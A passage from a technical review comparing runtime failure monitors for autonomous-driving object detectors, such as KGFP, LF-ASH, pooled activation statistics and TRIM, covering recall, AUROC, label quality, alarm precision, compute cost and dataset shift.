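*s* = **e**₁ · **e**₂ / (‖**e**₁‖ ‖**e**₂‖)

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24 / 25 = 0.96 and an angle of about 16 degrees. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees. KGFP raises an alarm when the cosine falls below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of more than about 33 degrees.

The angle gets this meaning only through training. Zimmermann and colleagues label each image as unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person, and train the encoders to produce small angles for safe images and large ones for unsafe images. KGFP is therefore a learned failure monitor like those trained on activations alone, except that it also takes DINO's features as input.

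They also expect the angle to give a warning by default. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an image unfamiliar to either network should produce a wide angle. But trained networks don't produce random vectors for unfamiliar images, so this expectation needs testing.

### How well KGFP finds missed people

The main measure is person recall on accepted images, which is the share of people YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor did not reject. Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary COCO images and left it unchanged for six unusual kinds of image from the COCO-O collection. The table gives person recall in percent.

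| Images | No monitor | Gram matrices | Nearest neighbours | ViM | ViM on DINO features | Classifier on DINO features | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 84.5 |
| Cartoon | 13.2 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 19.3 |
| Sketch | 24.9 | 26.0 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 34.0 | 26.3 | 29.5 |
| Painting | 29.7 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
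| Handmade | 31.5 | 31.5 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Tattoo | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Weather | 66.1 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Average of the six unusual kinds | 29.1 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 34.2 |

On COCO, KGFP raises recall from 64.3% to 84.5%, and its AUROC is 0.929. This is a strong result, but the gate raises recall by rejecting images rather than finding missed people, and the paper doesn't report how many images it rejects. Suppose nine images show one person each, all detected, and a tenth shows a crowd of 20, of whom the detector finds 8. Overall recall is 17 out of 29, or 59%. Rejecting the crowd image raises recall to 100%, although that image contains most of the people. As with TRIM, some of the gain may come from recognizing crowds.

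In the unusual images that KGFP accepted, the detector still missed about two thirds of the people (recall averaged 34.2%). This contradicts the paper's conclusion, which claims 85% recall "on both ID data and novel visual domains". Rain, snow and fog are more relevant to driving than tattoos and cartoons. In such weather, KGFP raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%, a much smaller gain than on ordinary photographs.

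These results also count against the idea that unfamiliar images trigger an alarm by default. The fixed threshold is probably part of the problem, because KGFP still ranks unsafe images above safe ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.803 on the six sets. A threshold chosen on ordinary photographs lets too many unsafe images through, and choosing a better one would require labeled images from the new conditions. The novelty methods improve here, with average AUROCs of 0.689 for nearest neighbours and 0.662 for ViM, because many of the detector's failures now come from unfamiliar input.

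### How much the second network adds

KGFP's lead over the novelty methods doesn't fairly measure what DINO contributes, because KGFP trains on failure labels and the novelty methods don't. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the classifier on DINO features, which uses the same labels and reaches 69.1% on COCO. This shows that DINO alone is not enough. A classifier that receives features from both networks reaches 83.7%, so measuring the angle adds only 0.8 percentage points, and it adds nothing on the unusual images. The 0.8-point gain may also be chance, since the paper reports KGFP's recall as 84.5% in one comparison and 85.1% in another.

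The experiments don't include a monitor trained on the same failure labels with YOLOv8's features alone. If that monitor also reached about 84%, DINO would be adding almost nothing. Without this comparison, the experiments can't show whether an outside reference helps catch failures that can't be detected from the detector's own activations. Replacing DINO with other general-purpose networks doesn't answer this either. Recall on COCO stays between 84.4% and 85.1% for all four networks tested, which could mean that they all provide the same useful knowledge or that the monitor relies mostly on the detector's features.

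Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP only on still photographs, not driving footage, with people as the only class. They didn't measure its latency. Running DINO on every image adds a network with 86 million parameters, which they acknowledge is a significant overhead. They suggest running the check only every few frames, but this could delay the alarm for a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

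## Which features find more failures on familiar data

To compare features fairly, researchers have to use the same detector, frames, failure label and tuning effort for each. Yatbaz and colleagues came close to this in 2024, when they trained monitors on five kinds of features for the same camera detectors. Their test frames come from the same dataset as the training frames, so the streets, cameras and weather are familiar.

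### Five kinds of features on the same frames

The comparison uses the KITTI and BDD datasets, with FCOS and Faster R-CNN as detectors. A frame counts as a failure when its mAP is below 0.5. The team used the same data split for every monitor and tuned the training settings for each one. They also tested a third detector, YOLOv8, but without the two weakest kinds of features. The table gives the AUROC, with the missed-alarm rate in brackets.

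| Dataset and detector | Box and image statistics | Pooled statistics | CLF | LFR | LF-ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.605 (23%) | 0.832 (32%) | 0.762 (45%) | 0.807 (37%) | 0.841 (49%) |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.572 (54%) | 0.840 (43%) | 0.741 (35%) | 0.815 (37%) | 0.830 (36%) |
| BDD, FCOS | 0.663 (97%) | 0.837 (20%) | 0.692 (33%) | 0.779 (24%) | 0.810 (11%) |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.666 (46%) | 0.825 (35%) | 0.697 (27%) | 0.762 (24%) | 0.768 (17%) |
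| KITTI, YOLOv8 | – | 0.901 (21%) | – | 0.856 (31%) | 0.920 (8%) |
| BDD, YOLOv8 | – | 0.769 (32%) | – | 0.814 (23%) | 0.818 (33%) |

Pooled statistics have the highest AUROC in three of the six settings, and LF-ASH has the highest in the other three, including both YOLOv8 settings. The average AUROC across all six is 0.834 for pooled statistics, 0.831 for LF-ASH and 0.805 for LFR. Taking the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each map therefore works about as well as training a network with 11.2 million weights on pruned maps.

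On KITTI, the gaps between the two leaders, LF-ASH and pooled statistics, are too small to mean much. The missed-alarm rates are consistent with a test set of only 98 failing frames for FCOS and 107 for Faster R-CNN. With so few failures, an AUROC of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.026, and the gaps are only about 0.01. LF-ASH's lead with FCOS also depends on what percentage of activations it removes. It beats pooled statistics at three of the five percentages tested and loses at the other two.

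BDD has many more frames, so the choice of test frames is less likely to explain the gaps there. Pooled statistics lead LF-ASH by 0.026 with FCOS and by 0.057 with Faster R-CNN, but trail it by 0.049 with YOLOv8, so the better method seems to depend on the detector. YOLOv8 has a different backbone from the ResNet-50 that the other two share, but the experiments don't show why that would favour learned features. Tuning is unlikely to be the reason, because the team chose LF-ASH's pruning percentages on FCOS and didn't adjust them for YOLOv8.

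### Fewer missed alarms or a lower threshold

Yatbaz and colleagues still prefer LF-ASH when there is plenty of training data, because it misses fewer failures on BDD. With FCOS, it misses 11% of failures, compared with 20% for pooled statistics. With Faster R-CNN, it misses 17%, compared with 35%. They argue that some unnecessary alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a real failure.

This is reasonable as a priority, but it doesn't establish that LF-ASH has the better features. Any monitor misses fewer failures if its threshold is lower. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, but the F1 scores allow a rough estimate for BDD, where the team describes failing and failure-free frames as fairly balanced. If half the frames were failures, the rates would be:

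| Detector | Features | Missed alarms | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Pooled statistics | 20% | 30% |
| FCOS | LF-ASH | 11% | 40% |
| Faster R-CNN | Pooled statistics | 35% | 19% |
| Faster R-CNN | LF-ASH | 17% | 38% |

LF-ASH misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, and the two changes are about the same size. Even if only a third of the frames were failures, its estimated false-alarm rate would be higher by about 7 percentage points with FCOS and 10 with Faster R-CNN. Some F1 scores elsewhere in the paper are inconsistent with the figures beside them, so these estimates are reliable for little more than the direction of the difference.

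Missed-alarm rates at a fixed threshold also vary between training runs. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained the best version of TRIM three times, its AUROC barely changed, but the share of failures it caught at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 2024 study reports one figure per setting, so retraining alone might change its missed-alarm rates by as much as the 9-point difference with FCOS.

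The advantage also disappears in other settings. With FCOS on BDD, LF-ASH misses more failures than pooled statistics at the four other pruning percentages. With YOLOv8 on BDD, LF-ASH misses 33%, pooled statistics miss 32%, and LFR, which doesn't prune, misses 23%. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show which method finds more failures. Until somebody publishes one, AUROC is the better guide, and LF-ASH and pooled statistics have about the same AUROC.

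### Did the box statistics get a fair test?

The box and image statistics have the lowest AUROC in all four settings where they were tested, on average 0.21 below pooled statistics. With FCOS on BDD, the monitor using them missed 97% of the failures. There are several reasons not to extend these results from one feature set to hand-designed features in general.

The features come from *Post-hoc Models for Performance Estimation of Machine Learning Inference* (Zhang, Oymak and Chen, 2021), which used a model to predict a number, such as the F1 score, for each everyday photograph. One aim was to help a phone with a small detector decide which images to send to a larger detector on a server. Yatbaz and colleagues adapted the model to predict "error" or "no error" on driving footage.

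The 2024 study also followed the weaker of the two classifier designs in the original paper, a small neural network. Zhang and colleagues found that the other, gradient boosting, did better in most of their tests. In one test, the classifier had to choose the best of four detectors for each image. The best single detector had a mean F1 score of 0.650, and a perfect choice for every image would have given 0.710. Gradient boosting reached 0.668, or 31% of the possible gain, and the neural network reached 0.654, or 7%.

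Two of the features, the class score and the location score, may also have been a poor fit. The class score reflects how strongly the number of objects in each class is associated with good performance, and the location score does the same for 25 regions of the image. Zhang and colleagues advise leaving both out when there are few training examples, as on KITTI. The class score is also less informative for a dataset with only two classes, vehicles and people, than for one with dozens.

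The KITTI scores also look suspiciously low next to the results of Rahman and colleagues, where the number of confident boxes alone would reach an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 on KITTI if its direction were reversed. Yatbaz and colleagues included the number of boxes in their feature set, but their monitor reached only 0.572 and 0.605. Although the detectors and failure labels differ between the two studies, a gap this large suggests that the classifier failed to learn from information in its inputs. On BDD, the box count alone would reach about 0.63, close to the 0.66 of the whole set, so the features themselves seem weak there.

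These features were somewhat useful in their original setting. Zhang and colleagues measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the images matches the true order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On one set of photographs, the correlation with the true F1 score was 0.58 for gradient boosting and 0.28 for the detector's confidence. They also found that features of the detector's output were more closely related to performance than features of the image, such as the number of corners.

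More importantly, the 2024 comparison includes no monitor that finds missed cars by comparing frames over time or the images of two cameras, as the one by Ramanagopal and colleagues does. The newer experiments with LFA, KGFP and TRIM don't include one either. These tracking and stereo methods are scored by average precision over suspected misses, which can't be converted into an AUROC over frames. So the best hand-designed monitors and the best activation monitors have not been compared on the same failures.

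A newer result might show that a simpler set of output features can compete, but it is unclear which features were tested. Keser and Knoll compare LFA with a baseline called SF, which they describe as softmax features, meaning the detector's confidence scores. However, they cite the paper by Rahman and colleagues on pooled activation statistics as its source. In the 2024 study, SF means statistical features, which are those pooled statistics, so the two SF rows should not be merged.

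On BDD, the baseline's AUROC was slightly higher than LFR's with both detectors (0.798 against 0.774 with DETR, and 0.701 against 0.697 with Faster R-CNN). On KITTI, it was lower than LFR's with both, and LFA beat the baseline on both datasets with both detectors. If the baseline uses only confidence scores, a trained monitor that needs only those scores would be about as good on BDD as one that needs the backbone's final layer. If the baseline uses pooled statistics instead, we can't use these results to judge output features.

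### How the failure label changes the scores

All these scores depend on which frames count as failures. The mAP rule can treat similar frames differently, as these invented examples show. The first three frames contain no false positives.

| Frame | mAP | mAP below 0.5? | Any missed object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 cars found, the only pedestrian missed | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 9 of 10 cars found, the only pedestrian missed | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
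| 6 of 10 cars found, no people in the scene | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| The only car found, but two false vehicle boxes score higher | 0.33 | Yes | No |

Under the mAP rule, missing the pedestrian counts as a failure only if the detector also misses a car, and missing four cars does not count as a failure. In the last frame, the detector finds every object, but its false positives push the mAP below the cut-off. A monitor trained on this label learns to predict a mixture of errors, some of which matter much more to safety than others.

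Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7 changes the scores more than changing the features does. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, it lowers LF-ASH's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.64 and raises the missed-alarm rate from 7% to 44%. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 alone lowers the AUROC by 0.079, more than the gap between LF-ASH and pooled statistics in any of the six settings. On BDD, the missed-alarm rate is lowest (28%) at the cut-off of 0.7, where the AUROC is also lowest, another sign that the two measures can move independently.

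Yatbaz and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.5 partly to tolerate errors on small or distant objects. They think a higher cut-off makes the monitor focus on subtle errors that may have little to do with safety, while a lower one leaves too few failures to learn from. Both effects are plausible, but the compromise is based on what the monitor can learn, whereas a safety engineer would start with which errors are dangerous.

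A missed-object label is closer to that question. It may also change which features do best. Pruning mostly made results worse with Keser and Knoll's version of the label, although other details of the set-up changed too.

These labels depend on chosen thresholds. Zimmermann and colleagues count a person as found only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.5, while TRIM's label accepts boxes with scores above 0.1. A well-placed box with a score of 0.2 around a pedestrian is therefore a detection under TRIM's rule and a miss under Zimmermann's. TRIM also varied the matching distance between 1 and 4 metres. Stricter matching raised the AUROC but left the false-alarm rate at 95% recall roughly the same, so it didn't make the monitor much more usable as an alarm.

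Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing label may be too coarse, since it treats a detector that misses one person in a crowd of 20 the same as one that misses all 20. They suggest that a monitor could instead predict the number of misses or their locations. Location probably matters more, because one missed pedestrian in the car's path is more urgent than five on the far pavement.

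### Objects missing from the labels

Every failure label also assumes that the original annotators drew a box around each real object, but on KITTI they often didn't. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through all 7,481 labeled images again. The annotators marked every visible object, drew boxes around the marks, and then gave at least 11 opinions on each object's class. The number of labeled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348.

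The new labels include 22,710 boxes that the original labels lack, equal to 57.4% of the original count. Most of these mark objects that are small, partly hidden or densely packed. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a class probability of at least 0.8 reduces the number to 961, or 2.4%. Some of the 22,710 boxes are in KITTI's "don't care" regions, which the original benchmark deliberately excludes from scoring, so not all of them are annotator errors.

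How much this affects a monitor depends on which objects its label covers. The 961 clearer objects affect at most 13% of the images, and fewer if some share an image. A label that includes every distant car is affected much more, because the original annotations omit about three of these cars per image on average.

Smaller checks found similar problems. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), correcting 97 KITTI images added 430 boxes. All but five marked cars, mostly ones that were distant, heavily hidden or cut off by the image edge. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate.

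The effect of a missing box depends on whether the detector found the object:

- If it did, the mAP rule treats the correct detection as a false positive and may mark a good frame as a failure. The missed-object rule is unaffected.
- If it didn't, both rules overlook the miss. A monitor that correctly raises an alarm then gets a false alarm on its record.

Keser and Knoll defend two of LFA's apparent false alarms on KITTI by pointing to missing labels. The detector found unlabeled distant vehicles in one frame and an unlabeled bicycle in the other. Because it found these objects, their missing labels don't make the alarms correct. An alarm would be correct only if the detector had also missed another unlabeled object in that frame.

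Annotations can also err by including objects that are almost completely hidden from the camera. *AutoVDC* (2025) found boxes around such objects in KITTI, though the objects may be present in the 3D data. A camera detector will miss such an object, and the miss will count as a failure, but a monitor has little chance of noticing it from the image.

Badly drawn boxes cause further errors, because a correct detection may not overlap a misplaced box enough to match it. Penquitt and colleagues found misaligned boxes equal to 5.5% of KITTI's original count under the stricter setting and 18.1% under the looser one. They also found that correcting the labels changed object detectors' scores but largely preserved their ranking. The ranking of failure monitors may be less stable, because the leading methods have close AUROCs and a single object can change a whole frame's label.

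### How many alarms are right

When failures are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. The TRIM experiments provide enough detail to work out the share of correct alarms for lidar. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contain a missed object and 5,101 don't. To catch 95% of the failures, the best version of TRIM has a false-alarm rate of 75.9%:

- correct alarms: 0.95 × 918 ≈ 872
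- false alarms: 0.759 × 5,101 ≈ 3,872
- share of alarms that are correct: 872 / (872 + 3,872) ≈ 18%

If the monitor raised an alarm on every frame, 15% of its alarms would be correct. At this setting, TRIM improves on that by only 3 percentage points. A higher threshold helps, but not very much:

| Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
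|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

When set to catch 99% of failing frames, every version tested had a false-alarm rate of at least 91.9%. The test frames are half a second apart and cover about 50 minutes of driving. At the 95% setting, the alarm would be falsely on for about 32 of those minutes. At the 50% setting, it would be falsely on for about 10 minutes and would miss half the failing frames.

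At 95% recall, the monitor that uses several frames raises roughly 300 fewer false alarms than the matching single-frame monitor, which raises about 4,173, a false-alarm rate of 81.8%.

A better detector would fail less often, so a monitor with the same error rates would raise an even smaller share of correct alarms. If the detector failed in 1% of 10,000 frames, a monitor with TRIM's rates at the 95% setting would raise 95 correct alarms and 7,514 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 80 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

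These frames come from a lidar detector and have a narrow missed-object label, so the numbers don't apply to the camera monitors in the 2024 comparison. Those monitors have higher AUROCs, and on BDD a much larger share of frames fails, which makes any alarm more likely to be correct. A car that combined a monitor's score with other evidence, such as disagreement between sensors, could also set a higher threshold for acting.

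### Computing cost

Hand-designed features are not necessarily fast to compute. Yatbaz and colleagues measured how long each monitor in their 2024 comparison took per frame, with the network running on a graphics card.

| Features | Preparing the features | Running the network | Peak memory for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and image statistics | 203.5 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.003 MB |
| Pooled statistics | 8.3 ms | 0.04 ms | 12.5 MB |
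| CLF | – | 0.2 ms | 8.7 MB |
| LFR | – | 3.0 ms | 77.9 MB |
| LF-ASH | 74.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 77.9 MB |

The box and image statistics use the smallest network but take by far the longest to prepare, at 204 milliseconds per frame, which would limit the monitor to about five frames a second. The image features probably account for most of that time, because finding corners and building a colour histogram requires a pass over every pixel, while counting boxes and averaging confidences involves only a handful of numbers. Ramanagopal and colleagues needed only about 5 milliseconds for their overlap features and random forest, although that excludes the tracking and stereo matching. Zhang and colleagues found the image features less informative, so leaving them out might make the box statistics much faster to prepare with little loss of accuracy.

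Pooled statistics take 8.4 milliseconds in total, about a ninth of LF-ASH's 77.6. Because their AUROCs are so similar, this speed is a strong practical reason to use pooling. LFR is faster still because it needs no preparation, but it had a lower AUROC than pooled statistics with every detector except YOLOv8 on BDD.

Faster code could narrow the gap. LF-ASH spends most of its time on pruning, which requires computing a percentile of the activations. TRIM computes two percentiles for each of its 640 maps, along with its other statistics, in less than a millisecond on a newer graphics card. The maps differ in size, but LF-ASH's 75 milliseconds are probably due more to its implementation than to the method itself.

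The processor timings in the 2024 study are harder to interpret. Without a graphics card, the networks took 1.1 to 3.2 seconds per frame. Even the tiny network for the box and image statistics took 1.1 seconds, which suggests the measurement includes a large fixed overhead. TRIM's temporal network runs in a fraction of a millisecond on a processor, and processing four frames instead of one accounts for only 0.052 milliseconds of that.

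## Which features still work when conditions change

A car will drive through weather, streets and lighting that were not in its monitor's training data. One prediction about this dataset shift is that simple features should transfer to new conditions, because a monitor that receives only a few summary numbers has little chance to memorize what one city looks like. Another is that learned features will also transfer if the training data vary enough, because the network then can't rely on a pattern that accompanies failure in only one place.

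Ferreira and colleagues distinguish dataset shifts that change how an image looks, such as fog, darkness or a faulty sensor, from those that change what it shows, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images. They recommend testing a monitor on every change that a safety analysis identifies, because it may handle one and not another.

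### Testing monitors on the other dataset

In their 2024 comparison, Yatbaz and colleagues took monitors trained on KITTI, which comes from one German city, and tested them on BDD, which comes from several parts of the United States. They then did the reverse. The table gives the AUROC, with the missed-alarm rate in brackets.

| Training and test data | Detector | Pooled statistics | CLF | LFR | LF-ASH |
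|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to BDD | FCOS | 0.614 (24%) | 0.500 (0%) | 0.361 (>99%) | 0.500 (0%) |
| KITTI to BDD | Faster R-CNN | 0.585 (86%) | 0.332 (85%) | 0.483 (>99%) | 0.433 (1%) |
| KITTI to BDD | YOLOv8 | 0.525 (62%) | – | 0.503 (0%) | 0.516 (13%) |
| BDD to KITTI | FCOS | 0.575 (2%) | 0.413 (0%) | 0.378 (0%) | 0.474 (0%) |
| BDD to KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.657 (13%) | 0.433 (94%) | 0.516 (91%) | 0.640 (1%) |
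| BDD to KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.673 (32%) | – | 0.593 (0%) | 0.535 (48%) |

For FCOS and Faster R-CNN, this table reverses the directions printed in the paper for pooled statistics, CLF and LFR, because the printed ones can't be right. The paper lists LFR as missing 99.91% of FCOS's failures on KITTI, but there are only 98 such failures, so the nearest possible rates are 99.0% and 100%. The rates printed for BDD match KITTI's failure counts instead, since 2.04% is 2 out of 98 and 13.08% is 14 out of 107. The LF-ASH rows seem to be labeled correctly. The YOLOv8 results come from a separate table, whose directions are unchanged here.

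Pooled statistics have the highest AUROC in all six rows, which supports the first prediction. But they still transfer poorly. Their AUROC is 0.18 to 0.26 lower than that of monitors trained and tested on the same dataset, and with YOLOv8 on BDD they are barely better than guessing.

The learned monitors are mostly at or below chance. The clearest exception is LF-ASH with Faster R-CNN on KITTI, at 0.640. It would beat pooled statistics there by a wide margin under the paper's printed labels, but once the labels are corrected it trails them by 0.017, a difference too small to be meaningful with 107 failing frames.

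CLF's AUROC of 0.332 is well below the 0.5 expected from chance. When a good frame is paired with a failure, CLF gives the good frame the higher failure score about two times out of three. Some pattern that was associated with failure on KITTI must be associated with success on BDD. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.668, but an engineer would have to collect labeled failures in the new place to know that they need reversing.

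### What a missed-alarm rate of zero means

Several monitors with poor AUROCs miss no failures, but that alone doesn't make them good monitors, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every frame also misses none. On KITTI's 1,496 test frames with FCOS, such a monitor would catch all 98 failures and raise 1,398 false alarms.

CLF and LFR almost certainly raised an alarm on every frame in this test. The paper gives both an F1 score of 0.0655, which matches 98 / 1,496, the accuracy of a monitor whose alarm is always on. On BDD, CLF and LF-ASH have an AUROC of exactly 0.500 and no missed alarms, as if they gave every frame the same score. Where LFR's missed-alarm rate is over 99%, it has the opposite problem and hardly ever raises an alarm.

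Pooled statistics can also perform poorly when conditions change. With FCOS on KITTI, the monitor using them missed only 2% of failures, but if the printed F1 score is again plain accuracy, it also raised false alarms on about 94% of good frames (all but 83 of 1,398).

### What else changed between the datasets

Yatbaz and colleagues left the box and image statistics out of this test because they had scored poorly on familiar data, so the study doesn't show whether those statistics transfer. Its result favours fixed summaries of the detector's activations over learned ones, but it isn't evidence for hand-designed features of the detector's output. The transfer from game images to KITTI by Ramanagopal and colleagues is more relevant to those features.

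The detector's failure rate also differs a lot between datasets. With FCOS, about 7% of KITTI's test frames are failures, compared with roughly half of BDD's. This rate doesn't directly affect AUROC, but it does affect which alarm threshold works well. A monitor trained on BDD may therefore raise far too many alarms on KITTI. This explanation fits the FCOS results but not those for Faster R-CNN, where CLF and LFR missed more than 90% of KITTI's failures.

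The datasets' annotations also differ. For example, BDD has no cyclist class, so Yatbaz and colleagues merged all classes into "vehicle" and "people". *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) warns that tests across datasets mix real differences in appearance with evaluation artefacts like this. The warning is about detectors, but the problem also affects failure labels because they depend on the same annotations.

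The most important question is whether the detector changed along with the images, and the paper doesn't say. The procedure trains a separate detector on each dataset, so a monitor trained on BDD could have been tested on KITTI images with either BDD's detector or KITTI's. The failure counts suggest that it was KITTI's, at least for pooled statistics, CLF and LFR. The cross-dataset test of these monitors included 98 failures with FCOS and 107 with Faster R-CNN, exactly as many as the KITTI-trained detectors produced in the ordinary test. Detectors trained on BDD's American roads would almost certainly have failed on a different number of KITTI's German frames.

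If so, the monitors received new images and new activations at once. Fine-tuning a detector on another dataset changes its filters, and a channel that responded strongly to wheels may respond less, or to something else. A learned monitor that depends on precise combinations of channels would degrade most. However, a car that drives to another city keeps its detector. The experiment may therefore be too pessimistic about a new city, and may better reflect what happens when a carmaker updates the detector and keeps the old monitor. Testing a fixed detector on new images and a new detector on familiar images would separate the two effects.

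In newer work, Keser and Knoll write that LFA generalizes beyond KITTI, but their evidence is a new monitor trained on BDD, so it's still unclear whether a monitor trained on one dataset would work on the other. LFA's attention puts more weight on different backbone stages for the two datasets, so a transferred monitor might rely on the wrong stage. It might also adapt, and only a cross-dataset test would show which happens.

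### Lost rankings and misplaced thresholds

A monitor can fail in a new place for two different reasons, and only one of them is easy to repair. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when its score is above 50, which works perfectly in its home city. It then moves to two others:

| City | Scores of good frames | Scores of failing frames | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 10, 20, 30 | 60, 70 | 1.0 |
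| A | 55, 62, 68 | 80, 90 | 1.0 |
| B | 55, 70, 90 | 60, 80 | 0.5 |

In both new cities, the monitor raises an alarm on all five frames, so it catches every failure but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. In city A, the failing frames still have the highest scores, and raising the threshold to 75 makes the monitor perfect again. In city B, the scores no longer rank both failing frames above the good ones, so any threshold low enough to catch both failures also flags two of the three good frames.

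Recalibration, which means choosing a new threshold, helps only in city A. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the values near 0.5 in the cross-dataset test mostly reflect a loss of ranking, which recalibration can't repair. KGFP, which Zimmermann and colleagues tested under visual shift, is closer to city A. Its ranking is usable, but its threshold lets too many unsafe images through.

When a test set mixes conditions, a threshold problem can also lower the AUROC. If the frames from the home city and city A go into one test, a failing frame from home (60) ranks below two good frames from city A (62 and 68). The combined AUROC falls to 22 / 24, or 0.92, although the ranking within each city is perfect. BDD mixes day, night and several kinds of weather, so part of the loss there could be a threshold problem. Reporting the AUROC separately for each condition would show how much of the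 loss is due to the threshold.

### Recalibrating for fog and night

The best figures on what recalibration can achieve come from detectors rather than monitors. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, choose the confidence threshold of a frozen YOLOv8 detector separately for each kind of weather. They want it to miss at most 20% of the objects in an average image. For each condition, they take the highest threshold τ that satisfies

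*n* / (*n* + 1) · *R*(τ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of labeled images from that condition, *R*(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the budget of 0.2. The 1 / (*n* + 1) term is a safety margin for small samples. With 99 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in the calibration images. The share of objects missed in new images then stays within the budget on average, as long as those images come from the same conditions.

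On DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought the miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in all of them, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image.

Night was much harder. With a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night on BDD. Recalibration brought the misses back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, too many for a planner to use. This is largely because the detector scores many real objects below clutter at night, so changing the threshold can only trade misses for false positives. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) also found night the most difficult of four conditions, and shows a scene where the detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses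 pedestrians and buses.

Engineers could set a monitor's threshold with the same formula by counting missed alarms instead of missed objects. With 99 labeled failing frames from fog and a 10% limit on missed alarms, the threshold could miss at most nine of those frames. With fewer than nine failing frames, no threshold would meet the limit, even one that missed none. Calibration is harder with a good detector because it produces few failures to calibrate on.

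Choosing the right threshold also requires identifying the weather, and Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators couldn't reliably detect fog. They propose a version that needs no weather label and estimates the probability that each box is real. It keeps a box if this probability is at least 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user accepts to avoid one miss. If λ is 9, it keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. This version does not yet have a guarantee on missed objects.

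### Inferring the conditions from one image

Another way to do without a weather label is to infer how the detector is performing from its activations. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, do this for a small YOLOv10 detector that finds people:

1. Distort labeled COCO photographs in 17 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, and run the unchanged detector on all of them.
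2. For each kind of distortion, measure recall, precision and false positives at every confidence threshold.
3. Reduce the detector's activation maps for each photograph to their means and maxima, and train a small network to predict from these the curves measured in step 2.

At runtime, the network receives the pooled statistics of one image, predicts the curves, and uses them to choose a threshold for that image. The best threshold ranges from about 0.27 for clear images to 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones.

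With one fixed threshold, the detector's F1 score averaged 0.641 over the undistorted images and the 17 distortions. With the predicted thresholds, it averaged 0.660, and the best possible threshold for each condition would have given 0.662. The method achieved about 92% of the possible gain, which was only 0.021.

Becker and colleagues also tested combinations of distortions that were absent from training. For these combinations, predicting the curves worked better on average than looking up stored curves for a known condition, and the advantage grew as the combinations differed more from the training conditions. The lookup was more accurate for intermediate strengths of familiar distortions.

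These results suggest that pooled statistics carry information about conditions and remain useful in some new conditions after varied training, but they don't show that the statistics can find failures under those conditions. In training, every foggy image has the same target curves, so the network learns how well the detector performs in fog, but not which foggy images contain a missed pedestrian. The distortions are also artificial, and the experiments include no monitor that learns from whole activation maps.

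### Does varied training data help?

The cross-dataset results offer some support for training on varied data. BDD covers more places and weather than KITTI, so monitors trained on it should transfer better. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, every monitor had a higher AUROC when trained on BDD and tested on KITTI than the reverse. With FCOS, only LFR did, and by just 0.017. BDD is also much larger, so the advantage may come from the number of frames rather than their variety. Most learned monitors trained on BDD still performed close to chance on KITTI.

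A cleaner test exists for hand-designed features of the detector's output. Yoo and colleagues estimate the mAP of a set of unlabeled images with two numbers:

estimated mAP = *w*₀ + *w*₁ · consistency + *w*₂ · reliability

Consistency is high when low-confidence boxes closely match the discarded candidates around them, which tends to happen when the detector repeatedly proposes boxes where there is no real object. Reliability is high when the candidates around high-confidence boxes also have high confidence. The method learns only three weights, *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂, so it can hardly memorize a dataset.

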